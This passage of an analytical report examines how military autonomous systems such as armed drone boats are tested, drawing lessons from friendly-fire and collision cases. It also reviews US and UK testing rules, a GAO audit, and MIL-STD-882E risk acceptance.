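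Gettysburg's identification system would have recognised the jets as friendly, but it was not working, and the sailors on watch didn't know that. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account of the investigation, according to which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. That is nearly three failures in a six-hour watch. A crew could easily get used to getting no reply from aircraft and stop treating it as a reason to hold fire.

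Several other sources of information had deteriorated. The data link that showed the positions of friendly aircraft was unreliable. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land and restored it only shortly before firing, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems. The crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the navy had a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but commanders recognised the danger too late for it to help.

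Testers could have included this combination. Suppose they list six conditions, each either present or absent: the identification system is down, the crew doesn't know it, the data link is poor, the ship's radar coverage is reduced, the early-warning radar is faulty, and friendly jets are coming in to land. A crew in a simulator could work through all 64 combinations in 16 hours, at 15 minutes each, though only the first friendly jet might surprise them. Deciding which six conditions to list was therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of cases.

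The investigators mostly blamed people. They found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted by Task & Purpose) and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had no part in planning that day's strike. In a statement quoted by Janes, the navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. A usual test of the machine would leave out this input, because a sailor who fails to object enters nothing into the machine.

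The navy's engineers then found that the identification software problem affected many ships. An officer told The War Zone that the navy had spent over $55 million since the incident on fixing faults in Aegis. The navy also started 15 training initiatives. More than 30 of its surface ships had been in sustained combat by then, so many crews had been exposed to the fault before it contributed to a shootdown.

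### A reset to a dangerous default

On 5 December 2001, an American airman north of Kandahar mistakenly directed a 2,000-pound bomb onto a command post occupied by American troops and Afghan allies, including Hamid Karzai, the country's future president. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, reported a senior defence official's explanation to the Washington Post that, before the strike, the airman had changed the battery in the GPS receiver he was using to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position. An early Pentagon count, in *Defense Department Report, December 5*, put the dead at three American soldiers and five Afghan fighters.

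After a battery change, the receiver displayed its own location, as the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* explains. The airman radioed the coordinates on the screen without re-entering the target. StrategyPage (2002), a less reliable source, says he was reading coordinates a second time because he had first worked out the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for navy jets, and then had to provide it in decimal degrees for the air force.

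The receiver and the bomb both worked correctly. The receiver's default was to show the user's own position when it started, which is what someone lost in the mountains needs, so it would have passed a component test. The default is dangerous only when the user is trying to read out someone else's position. Neither coordinate looks wrong on its own, and a tired airman can't tell from the digits alone that they give his own position.

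A test could have included the battery change with almost no extra work. For the patrol boat, testers could restart the console after each of its 40 commands. Doing this under each of the 33 setups that cover every pair of settings would take 1,320 simulated runs, or 22 minutes at one run a second. They would need to check both what the boat does after the restart and what the operator thinks it is doing. If the weapon returns to "locked" while the operator believes it is still defending the boat, that is a failure even though the gun does not fire.

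The military was still reviewing the bombing in late March 2002, according to Lawrence Journal-World (2002), so the explanation rests on what officials told newspapers, which is weaker evidence than the tapes from Vincennes. Training users to remember that the receiver shows its own position after a restart would not protect anyone who forgot. Designers could make the receiver leave the target field blank after a restart, or label its own position so clearly that nobody could read it out as a target.

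Stopping is a common default for autonomous boats, but it can be dangerous. Reuters' *US Navy's Drone Program Could Use Ukrainian Help* describes a navy test off California in July 2025 in which one drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled one, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic built one boat and BlackSea Technologies built the other. The Wall Street Journal also reported that boats in the 2025 trials rejected their inputs and stopped.

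Rejecting a bad input and stopping is sensible for a single boat in open water. In a group, each stopped boat becomes an obstacle to the others, and a command that every boat rejects could stop them all in front of an enemy. Tests of single boats can't show either problem. Testers should send the patrol boat a message it will reject while a second boat follows close behind, and then send the same message to both boats.

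Shannon Prior, a spokesperson for Anduril, which supplied autonomy software for some of the navy's drone boats, told Reuters that a broader set of failures in tests and in combat were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. She said the company pushed its systems to the limit to improve them. That is a fair description of developmental testing, but "hundreds of tests" is little evidence of reliability without a count of the failures and a description of the conditions. Even 300 representative tests with no failures would support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 1%.

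### Confusion over who has control

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the captain had noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the ship's speed at the same time, so he ordered another sailor to take over the speed at the next console. A sailor carrying out this order unknowingly moved the steering there too.

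The ship's steering was in a backup mode that let a sailor at one console take control without agreement from the sailor at the other. The helmsman announced that he had lost steering. The rudders still worked, but control had passed to another sailor, who didn't know he had it. The crew then slowed one of the two propellers, but their controls were not linked, so the other kept turning fast and the ship swung into the tanker's path.

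Every command in this sequence was valid. Each transfer between consoles would have worked when tested, and a covering array of console settings might even have included the fatal arrangement. To see the failure, testers needed two sailors in heavy traffic who had different beliefs about how the consoles were set. They also needed operators who were representative of the actual crew, since some of the bridge crew had come from another ship with different controls. The navy later decided to replace touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, whose position a sailor can see and feel.

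Software, as well as people, can control an autonomous vehicle. In the navy's June 2025 trial, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water, according to the four people Reuters cites. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* dates the accident to 23 June and reports that the navy ended the test early and asked the Coast Guard and local harbour patrol to help with the rescue.

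It is less certain why the drone accelerated. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, a blog post, quotes an account in which the drones' engines were meant to be in neutral and their autonomy switched off until they were far out at sea. The drones in that trial ran software from either Anduril or L3Harris. The account is second-hand, and on its own it can't show which person or program gave the command that moved the drone. If it is right, the captain of the support boat thought he controlled a drone whose autonomy software was already on.

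The same confusion could arise when a support crew tows the patrol boat out of harbour. The operator on shore, the support crew or the boat's own software might have control. If the operator and the support captain each believe one of these three has it, there are 27 combinations of fact and belief, and both people are right in only three. Testers could stage the other 24 in a simulator in six hours, at 15 minutes each. In each run, they would tell one or both people something false about who had control, order a normal task and see whether anyone discovered the error before the boat moved.

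Towing a vessel while its autonomy is switched on is also easy to leave out of the operating envelope, because nobody intends to do it. The safest way to test it would be with a rope that releases under a strong pull and with no one aboard the towing boat.

### Operators who change how the system works

Users also behave in ways designers don't expect when they are trying to make the equipment work better. On Vincennes, the most important internal voice channel was meant only for the officers coordinating the fight, but many others connected to it to find out what was happening. The sound deteriorated, and the crew had to switch between two channels during the seven minutes the airliner was in the air. A test with only the intended users on the channel would not have revealed the problem.

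The captain had also moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him for the Persian Gulf, so that the officer could advise him directly. A less experienced officer took over the console that normally coordinated the ship's air defence. General Crist thought this removed a check on reports from below, though he considered the change sound given the information available at the time.

More recently, the army held its Project Convergence exercise at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert from 20 to 29 July 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, troops from five countries tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations against an American regiment that played the enemy and could act freely. A British brigadier said this made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation. The exercise was a field experiment, and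 drone failures were often part of its purpose.

The Wall Street Journal's report on the exercise was critical. According to a summary by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, servers overheated and batteries ran down in temperatures of around 43°C. Soldiers soaked T-shirts in icy water and wrapped them around antennas that kept failing. They flew their drones only during limited periods and for no more than half the maximum flight time, to save the batteries and avoid losing aircraft. Some drones still drifted behind rocky peaks in strong winds and lost their links.

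The human input here was the soldiers' response to the heat, not the heat itself. An operator who lands a drone after 20 minutes when it can fly for 40 needs twice as many flights to watch the same area for the same time. That means twice as many launches, landings and reconnections, and more occasions to swap a battery. A developer who had tested mostly long flights would have tested the part of the mission that these soldiers used least. The drone's specification probably also didn't cover how an antenna should perform inside a wet T-shirt.

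Some soldiers also left batteries and transport cases behind so that they could carry the drones to their observation positions, according to Fakti's *WSJ*, a summary that draws on DefenseScoop's reporting. One drone kit weighed about 13.6 kilograms. A test that starts with a full set of batteries next to the launch site would miss the decisions a soldier makes with only one battery.

Accounts of the Journal's report differ on how the soldiers used autonomy. Minval writes that the drones were not fully autonomous and that AI did not help their operators, which would be a limit of the equipment. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, an Arabic summary, says the soldiers did not fully use the drones' autonomous abilities. If that was the soldiers' choice, the army could have learned little about how these troops would fight from good test results for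 the autonomy software. An army can find out which account is true by recording every time an operator switches the autonomy off and asking why.

Much of the technology worked. A Shadow drone kept its connection when the opposing force tried to jam it, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Military officials said data sharing cut the time for planning missions and briefing troops by two-thirds, according to Sky News Arabia. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the army's chief of staff, said the exercise let the army check companies' claims about their products. The exercise provides better evidence of how soldiers adapt to a new drone than of how often the drone fails, because the soldiers had already changed how they used it.

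### What the records leave out

Investigators work backwards from one disaster, which makes the missing test look more obvious than it was. The six conditions for Gettysburg came from a report on what went wrong. Before the shootdown, testers would have had to choose them from a much longer list that included false radar contacts, wrong maps, two ships firing at the same target and many other plausible problems. A fair reviewer of a test programme would look at the list its testers had and how they chose from it.

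Secrecy hides some of the inputs. The public version of the Vincennes report leaves out the rules of engagement and much of the intelligence. Cox notes that the navy also withheld at first the fact that the ship had entered Iranian territorial waters, which bears on why the captain was in a gunfight. In the Gettysburg case, the navy published its findings but removed the names of those involved and any punishments. A manufacturer's account of a failure may stay confidential for commercial reasons, in which case testers at other companies can't learn from it.

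Accidents also don't give a failure rate, because nobody publishes a full count of the times the same input did no harm. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area of one air-traffic centre near the Gulf in the week ending 13 July 1988. If that week was typical, about 92,000 passed through in a year, but nobody knows how many came within range of a nervous American crew. The Defense Science Board said that with some 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot batteries, there may have been millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could be expected to kill someone.

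Near misses would give testers many more cases, but crews don't always notice or report them. The second jet near Gettysburg is well documented because investigators were already examining the first. An operator who sends a drone the wrong coordinates and corrects them in time may tell nobody, although testers could learn as much from her mistake as from a fatal one.

Even a good recording can omit the most important input. The Vincennes tapes preserved the radar measurements and many of the crew's button presses, but not the actions at the displays used by the captain and his air-warfare adviser. Investigators had to rely on memory for what the two men had looked at, and several witnesses remembered altitudes that differed from those on the tapes. The patrol boat's designers could avoid this problem by recording what each screen showed, which contact the operator had selected and every change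 in who controlled the boat. They would need to start recording with the first trial, because an accident may happen then.

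## What official rules require and what audits find

Official rules cover which trials testers must run in much more detail than how good the results must be. In the United States, the main rules for weapons are in Directive 3000.09, and a 2024 manual adds instructions for operational testers. The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed in early September 2026, and an update could change any of the duties in the 2023 edition.

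### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In the 2012 edition of the directive, the Department of Defense said that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt. In the 2023 edition, it says that these measures will "provide sufficient confidence" of this. Testers can meet this weaker standard, whereas no finite number of successful runs can rule out a failure.

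The change is incomplete, because the section of the 2023 directive that lists the testing duties still gives their purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The directive also doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. The patrol boat's testers need 230 runs without a failure to be 90% confident that it fails less than once in 100 encounters, and 46,050 to be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000. The directive states that the standard should match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, which suggests the larger number for a boat with a machine gun. It also assigns a senior official to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, but it contains no thresholds itself.

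The duties are more specific about what to test. They apply to every weapon the directive covers, however the military buys it.

| Duty | What it could mean for the patrol boat |
|---|---|
| Test in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt | A red team changes its approach after each failed attempt |
| Analyse unanticipated behaviour | Testers find out why two boats keep circling each other |
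| Confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the autonomy with new data | Engineers teach the classifier a new type of dinghy, and testers time them |
| Check after each change that critical safety features still work | The "cease fire" tests run again after every software update |
| Watch for changes in the design or the environment that call for more tests | The navy retests the boat before moving it to a busier harbour |

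The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so these duties would not apply to a version of the patrol boat without its gun. The navy's June 2025 trial showed, however, that a drone boat can capsize another vessel without firing a shot.

### Operators, bystanders and unexpected use

The directive requires that a weapon's controls be easy for trained operators to understand. The controls should make clear which actions the operators need to take, which the system will take, what state the system is in, and how to switch its functions on and off. A console that still displayed the weapon mode from the previous watch would fail these requirements. The backup steering mode on USS John S. McCain would also fail them if the directive covered ship controls. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained.

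The directive has no matching requirement for people without training, such as the fishing crews around the patrol boat. It treats them as "non-targets" whose safety the design must consider, not as people whose behaviour could mislead the weapon. The requirement for realistic conditions arguably covers them, but a programme could claim to have met it by testing with fishing boats that hold a steady course.

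The directive deals with unexpected use mainly by forbidding it. Commanders must use a weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and operator training. This rule works when a commander knows he is doing something new. But when the captain of USS Vincennes moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, he probably saw the move as good management rather than a departure from tested conditions.

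Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that a system is in place to monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and "use". But the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against materiel targets (equipment, not people). The patrol boat's supervised mode seems to qualify, although it's debatable whether a dinghy with a crew is a materiel target. For exempt weapons, the monitoring duty refers only to changes in the design and the operational environment. If the navy reads "environment" narrowly, it doesn't have to check whether tired operators have started approving every alert.

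The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing duties, so on a plain reading the navy would still have to test the boat.

### The manual for operational testers

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoDM 5000.101, 2024) covers human users in more detail. Testers must identify which tasks the system and the person carry out together, how they are meant to do them, and what might stop them. They must also evaluate how easy the system is to use, how often it does its assigned tasks correctly, how quickly it responds to users, and how often it does something unintended. Misuse comes under system safety, alongside accidents and mistakes.

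The manual's workload measure is oddly narrow because it covers how much work the system can handle, whereas human-factors specialists normally mean how much the operator can handle. The patrol boat might follow thirty craft easily while its operator loses track after eight. Elsewhere the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, so testers have grounds for measuring the operator's workload as well as the system's.

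The choice between "must" and "may" also affects what a busy programme will do. The work "may include" testing the AI model on its own, including under attack, but it "must include" evaluating how the model interacts with the rest of the system and with its users. It seems right to require the second, given how often working components have contributed to accidents.

The manual's best protection against unexpected inputs is a set of test data that the developers never see. It can't share any examples with the training data, it has to contain conditions outside those data, and it should grow over time. It must also allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs". For the patrol boat, this set might include recordings from a harbour that the developers never visited and console logs in which a sailor sent "resume patrol" twice. Secrecy matters because developers who know the test cases can fix those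 cases without fixing the underlying fault. The manual doesn't say how many of the inputs should be erroneous, so a programme could include very few.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled, because the methods for testing it are the most mature. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until their test procedures have matured too. The manual therefore covers the patrol boat's image classifier but not the language model that interprets typed orders. The boat as a whole must still meet the directive's general requirements because it is armed. Whether a planning assistant built on a language model is a weapon system is disputed, and if the Pentagon doesn't count it as one, neither document might apply to its testing.

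### British rules and international commitments

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, not just weapons, and puts five ethical principles into practice: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Under these principles, the people concerned must understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role, and the ministry must define how people will control it throughout its life. The reliability principle calls for further testing as a system learns or moves into a new context. A crew with different habits may be a new context even in the same harbour, but it's much easier to overlook than a change of harbour.

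The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises what the ministry's responsible-AI officers have done about governance, risk management, training and accountability. It is the ministry's account of its own work, so it is weaker evidence of compliance than an outside audit would be.

International commitments on testing are general and not legally binding. In the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative, participating states agreed that military AI should undergo rigorous testing within its well-defined uses. They also agreed to check that systems that keep learning don't lose their critical safety features. Limiting testing to "well-defined uses" leaves out tests beyond the operating envelope, as American policy also does.

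Parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. Under one of them, risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment, but the principles do not specify how much testing is enough. An expert group has since worked on elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026, which had not yet met as of late October. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a specific testing requirement.

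### An audit of ten projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its 14 October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examines how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO selected ten of the department's components, such as military services and defence agencies, and surveyed each about one project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

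KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the main answers. The table's last column shows the 95% confidence range that would apply to all the Pentagon's projects if GAO had chosen the ten at random.

| What officials told GAO | Number | Range if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
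| The project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Even if GAO had sampled projects at random, the third answer could apply to anywhere from about 25 to nearly 250 of the 378. But GAO chose its cases, and taking one project per component gave an agency with three projects the same weight as a service with a hundred. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the Pentagon as a whole from the percentages.

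Officials on three of the ten projects could not say whether anyone would watch for failures in service, which shows that a problem exists however GAO chose the projects. But ten projects are too few to rule out a problem elsewhere. Even if officials on all ten had promised monitoring, and GAO had chosen the projects at random, as many as a quarter of the other projects might still have lacked it.

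Testing is meant to find risks, so the six projects with identified risks aren't necessarily the six worst. A team that has listed the ways fishing crews might confuse its boat is ahead of one that hasn't looked. The other four projects may be safer, at an earlier stage, or less well tested. To find out which, auditors would need to know what each team did to look for risks, what it found, and what it changed afterwards.

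Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty about monitoring. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction. The directive already requires some monitoring of weapons, but the memo may be the only guidance on monitoring surveillance tools. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) states the finding on requirements more strongly, reporting that in four cases no requirements matched the tenets.

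The audit gives firmer evidence about the office that was supposed to help these teams, because its figures are counts rather than estimates from a sample. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. These figures don't measure how well anyone tested a weapon, and the department leaves most of the work to its components.

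The working council where components discuss such problems stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed only in August 2025, so for most of a year, services that interpreted a testing principle differently could not settle it there. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Four components told GAO they ran into difficulties during the gap that joint discussion might have eased. The council still had no charter setting out its duties and how often it must meet, although the Department of Defense had called for one in its 2022 plan.

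ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing problem. The Pentagon had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. Officials also told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, which is a stronger reason for doubt.

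### Fewer testers and shorter schedules

The Pentagon has also reduced the office that oversees operational testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. In his memo, he argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere.

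The services' own test agencies plan and carry out operational tests, so halving this office's staff doesn't halve the number of trials. But the directive and the manual both depend on the office. For the programmes it oversees, it approves operational test plans, judges whether the tests were rigorous enough and decides on exceptions to the manual. It also sets standards for collecting data after fielding. With half the people, it will presumably have to examine fewer programmes or spend less time on each. The effects may not show for years, because a system with an undetected fault can look the same as one without it.

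In January 2026, the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy that prioritises speed. It set a target of making new AI models available within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that can waive test requirements not set by statute. The board can't waive operational testing of major weapons programmes, which Congress requires by law. The directive and the manual are department policy, but it is unclear how far the board could relax their testing requirements, especially since the directive has its own waiver procedure.

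A thirty-day test period limits some kinds of evidence much more than others. A simulator that completes one run a second can finish 2.6 million runs in that time, while live trials at ten a day produce only 300. Trials with people are the most limited, because the testers must find and train dozens of operators, then surprise each one for the first time.

A month may be enough to test a chatbot that helps a clerk draft reports, but it may not be enough for a model that interprets orders to an armed boat. Most of the models the target covers are also generative, and the operational testing manual has no procedures for generative models yet.

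### Learning from use

Project Agincourt puts even more emphasis on speed. Under its plan, the military would choose which systems to buy in large numbers based on how they perform in exercises and combat.

The case for early use is stronger than some critics suggest. Within days, soldiers at Fort Irwin came up with the idea of an antenna inside a wet T-shirt, which someone writing a test plan in an office probably wouldn't have thought of. Use also produces evidence faster than trials can. The hypothetical fleet of twenty patrol boats would have 30,000 encounters in a month, about as many as in eight years of live trials. Those encounters would involve real fishing crews, operators and possibly attackers, so the navy wouldn't have to guess how often each condition occurs.

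Delay also carries risks. Suppose crewed boats lose one sailor every two months in attacks that uncrewed boats would have faced instead. Six more months of testing would then mean three more deaths. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth argued more generally that moving too slowly is a greater risk to national security than "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

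Whether he is right about a particular weapon depends on how many people its undiscovered faults would kill. Early fielding saves lives overall if those six months of testing would have prevented two deaths, but not if they would have prevented ten. The navy can't know which without some testing. Early fielding also shifts risk from sailors, who accepted danger when they enlisted, to fishermen, who had no say and could be killed by a fault.

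A boat that fails once in 10,000 encounters would be expected to fail three times in the month with 30,000. A needless warning would do little harm and would reveal the flaw, but if the boat fires on a trawler, people die from a flaw the navy could have found in a simulator. Enemies will also be watching, and may find the weakness before the navy fixes it.

Combat results can mislead the people who choose what to buy. Suppose the military sends twenty drone designs on ten missions each, and every design really succeeds 70% of the time. About three of the twenty will succeed at least nine times by luck. A commander who orders thousands of those three will find that they still succeed only 70% of the time. Ten missions are also too few to reveal a fault that appears once in a thousand missions. Crews are also more likely to report that a drone hit its target than that it nearly hit the wrong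 one.

Speed and testing needn't conflict as much as both sides suggest. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes how GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the methods of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly in short rounds and collect user feedback throughout development. GAO found that the Pentagon's policies largely lacked these practices for the types of programme that account for most of its weapons spending, though its policies for software and urgent purchases included more of them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly recommends that programme offices, testers and operators work together from an early stage to keep revising their measures, because systems with good technical scores may not perform well in operations.

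The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part. It rejected the one that matters most for human inputs, which was that the navy require continuous input from end users in its test plans. The navy replied that its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators when they define missions and measures. But operators who help define the measures at the start can't yet report how they use the finished console, such as on a night shift.

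Testers learn from early use only if somebody records what happened and passes it on. The fact that the three officials didn't know about monitoring therefore weakens the case for speed as well as the case that the tests were adequate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that federal agencies collect lessons from buying AI and apply them to later purchases. Without such records, a second programme office could buy the same component and discover the same fault in its own operations.

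## Deciding to field a system with risk remaining

Before the patrol boat enters service, someone has to combine the results from covering arrays, simulations, operator trials and red teams and decide whether the boat may start work. Richard and colleagues distinguish testers, who produce data, from evaluators, who judge the data against stated criteria, and from the authority who decides on fielding. That authority usually sits outside the test organisation and also weighs military need, cost and schedule.

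### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It consists of that claim, the test evidence for it, and the reasons the evidence should hold in service. The Department of Defense guidebook includes assurance cases among its recommended methods.

Richard and colleagues worry most about cases where no argument connects the test evidence to the claim. A programme can state a claim, attach a thousand test results and appear well assured, although nobody has examined why those results should apply at sea. Testers collect evidence from one version of a system, under certain conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures. The evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as each of these matches real use.

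Suppose the navy wants to claim that no engagement follows a mistaken or withdrawn command. Analysts first have to define the words. An engagement begins when the gun receives a firing signal. The operator withdraws a command by sending "cease fire". A command is mistaken if she would not have given it had she known which craft she was selecting or which mode the weapon was in. A short case might then look like this:

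| Step | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After "cease fire" reaches the boat, the gun receives no firing signal until the operator authorises fire again | Nine timing runs around a burst, and every pair of commands under 33 setups |
| 2 | If the radio link fails before "cease fire" arrives, the gun locks itself | Runs in which testers cut the link at each stage of an engagement |
| 3 | Operators notice a wrong target or weapon mode before the gun fires | 59 representative operators, each surprised once, who all stopped the engagement |
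| 4 | Untested commands, timings and operators will give the same results as the tested ones | An argument only |

Step 4 depends on tested inputs representing untested ones. The argument that they do can be strong for withdrawn commands. Engineers might show that the firing code checks a single stored value, "stopped" or "not stopped", and that only "cease fire" and a new authorisation can change it. The order of the earlier commands then makes no difference.

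Nobody can show anything similar for mistaken commands. After 59 successes, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of operators would miss the kind of error planted in the tests, but they have learned little about other errors. The evidence therefore can't support the word "no" in the claim.

### Rating a risk and signing for it

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E, sets out how programmes rate the risk that remains. Analysts give each hazard a severity and a probability. A catastrophic accident could cause a death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could leave someone partially disabled for life or put three people in hospital. The standard combines severity and probability like this:

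| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the standard, a hazard that could kill someone stays at Medium risk or above unless engineers eliminate it, and programmes cannot count training or warnings as elimination.

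"Improbable" generally means less than one in a million, but the rating depends on whether the programme measures the chance per encounter or over the system's life. A patrol boat that meets 50 craft a day for 20 years has 365,000 encounters. If the chance of a wrong shot is one in a million in each encounter, the boat has about a 31% chance of firing at least one in its life. Keeping that lifetime chance below one in a million would require a rate of less than 3 wrong shots per trillion encounters. The standard requires programmes to document their numerical definitions, so a reviewer can check which measure the navy used.

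The standard says the probability of software failure is "difficult at best" to determine and uses the software's degree of control instead. Its strictest category, "autonomous", covers software that controls potentially dangerous hardware when nothing else can be relied on to detect a problem and intervene in time. The definition in Directive 3000.09 depends instead on who selects the target.

If such software could kill, the programme must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety testing. This applies even if an independent safety mechanism would have time to intervene. It also applies to displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent a death, so the screen that shows the boat's weapon mode may need as much scrutiny as the software that fires the gun. If the programme skips any of this work, it must record the software's contribution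 to risk as High. The manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept a High risk.

Under the standard, department instructions determine who signs for a risk. The systems-engineering rules in those instructions moved into the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020). Normally, the service's top acquisition official accepts High risks, and the program manager accepts Medium and Low ones. Serious risks go to a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs. A representative of the users must also agree to High and Serious risks, but fishing crews have no representative in this process.

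MIL-STD-882E still has no published successor. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the version amended in September 2023 as current. According to DeLuca and Vega, two Pentagon officials, that amendment was meant to bring civilian harm into safety reviews of future weapons. They reported in slides from October 2024 that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A new edition, 882F, would follow only if the working group recommended a revision and a higher council approved it.

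### A probability for an input nobody foresaw

The standard requires someone to accept the risk of *known* hazards before a system exposes people to them. An input that nobody has thought of is not in the hazard records, so nobody rates or accepts its risk.

Analysts can at least estimate how often something new will happen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method during wartime codebreaking. It divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose the navy has logged 6,000 watches in trials and exercises, and 12 kinds of unexpected operator behaviour appeared once each. The chance that the next watch brings a kind nobody has seen is about 12 in 6,000, or 1 in 500. This estimate assumes that future watches resemble past ones, and an adversary will try to make them different.

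It also doesn't show how dangerous the new behaviour will be. One analyst might guess that 1 new kind in 100 would lead to a fatal shot, and another 1 in 100,000. If the programme defines its probability levels per watch, the first guess gives 1 in 50,000, which is Remote, and the risk is Serious. The second gives 1 in 50 million, which is Improbable, and the risk is Medium. There are no data to support one guess over the other, but the choice determines whether the program executive officer has to sign or the program manager can. The manager is also responsible for the programme's cost and schedule, so he has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

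Programmes could avoid false precision by recording the risk from behaviour not seen in testing as a separate, unrated risk. The record would include the estimated rate of new behaviour and the safeguards that would limit the harm. The person approving the system would then know that part of the decision rests on judgment.

### Limits on use, confirmation steps and defaults

MIL-STD-882E ranks ways of reducing risk by how well they work. Removing the hazard through design comes first, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, devices that interrupt an accident, warnings, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programmes should avoid relying only on the last group when an accident could kill or seriously injure someone.

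A limit on use can belong at either end of this ranking. A rule in the manual against using the supervised weapon mode near trawlers is a procedure that a tired operator may forget, but she can't select the mode if engineers have removed it. Removing both modes in which the gun can fire cuts the number of possible setups only by half, from about 16.8 million to 8.4 million, but it eliminates every setup in which the boat could shoot a fisherman. It also leaves the boat able only to warn attackers.

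The navy could choose a milder limit, such as switching off the text box and allowing the supervised mode only in a zone closed to fishing. But a trawler with a dead engine could still drift into the zone. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from developers of self-driving cars, who specify the roads, weather and speeds a car should handle and then sample tests from those conditions. They acknowledge that this is harder in war, where an adversary contests the conditions and nobody can describe them as reliably in advance.

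A confirmation step gives the operator a second chance to catch a slip, but if she takes three seconds to answer "Fire on contact 12?", a dinghy at 30 knots gets about 46 metres closer. An operator who sees the question many times a day may also start pressing "yes" without reading it. Having her select the craft again on the camera picture would catch a mistyped number more reliably. It wouldn't help if she firmly believes that a pilot launch is an attacker, because she would select the launch both times.

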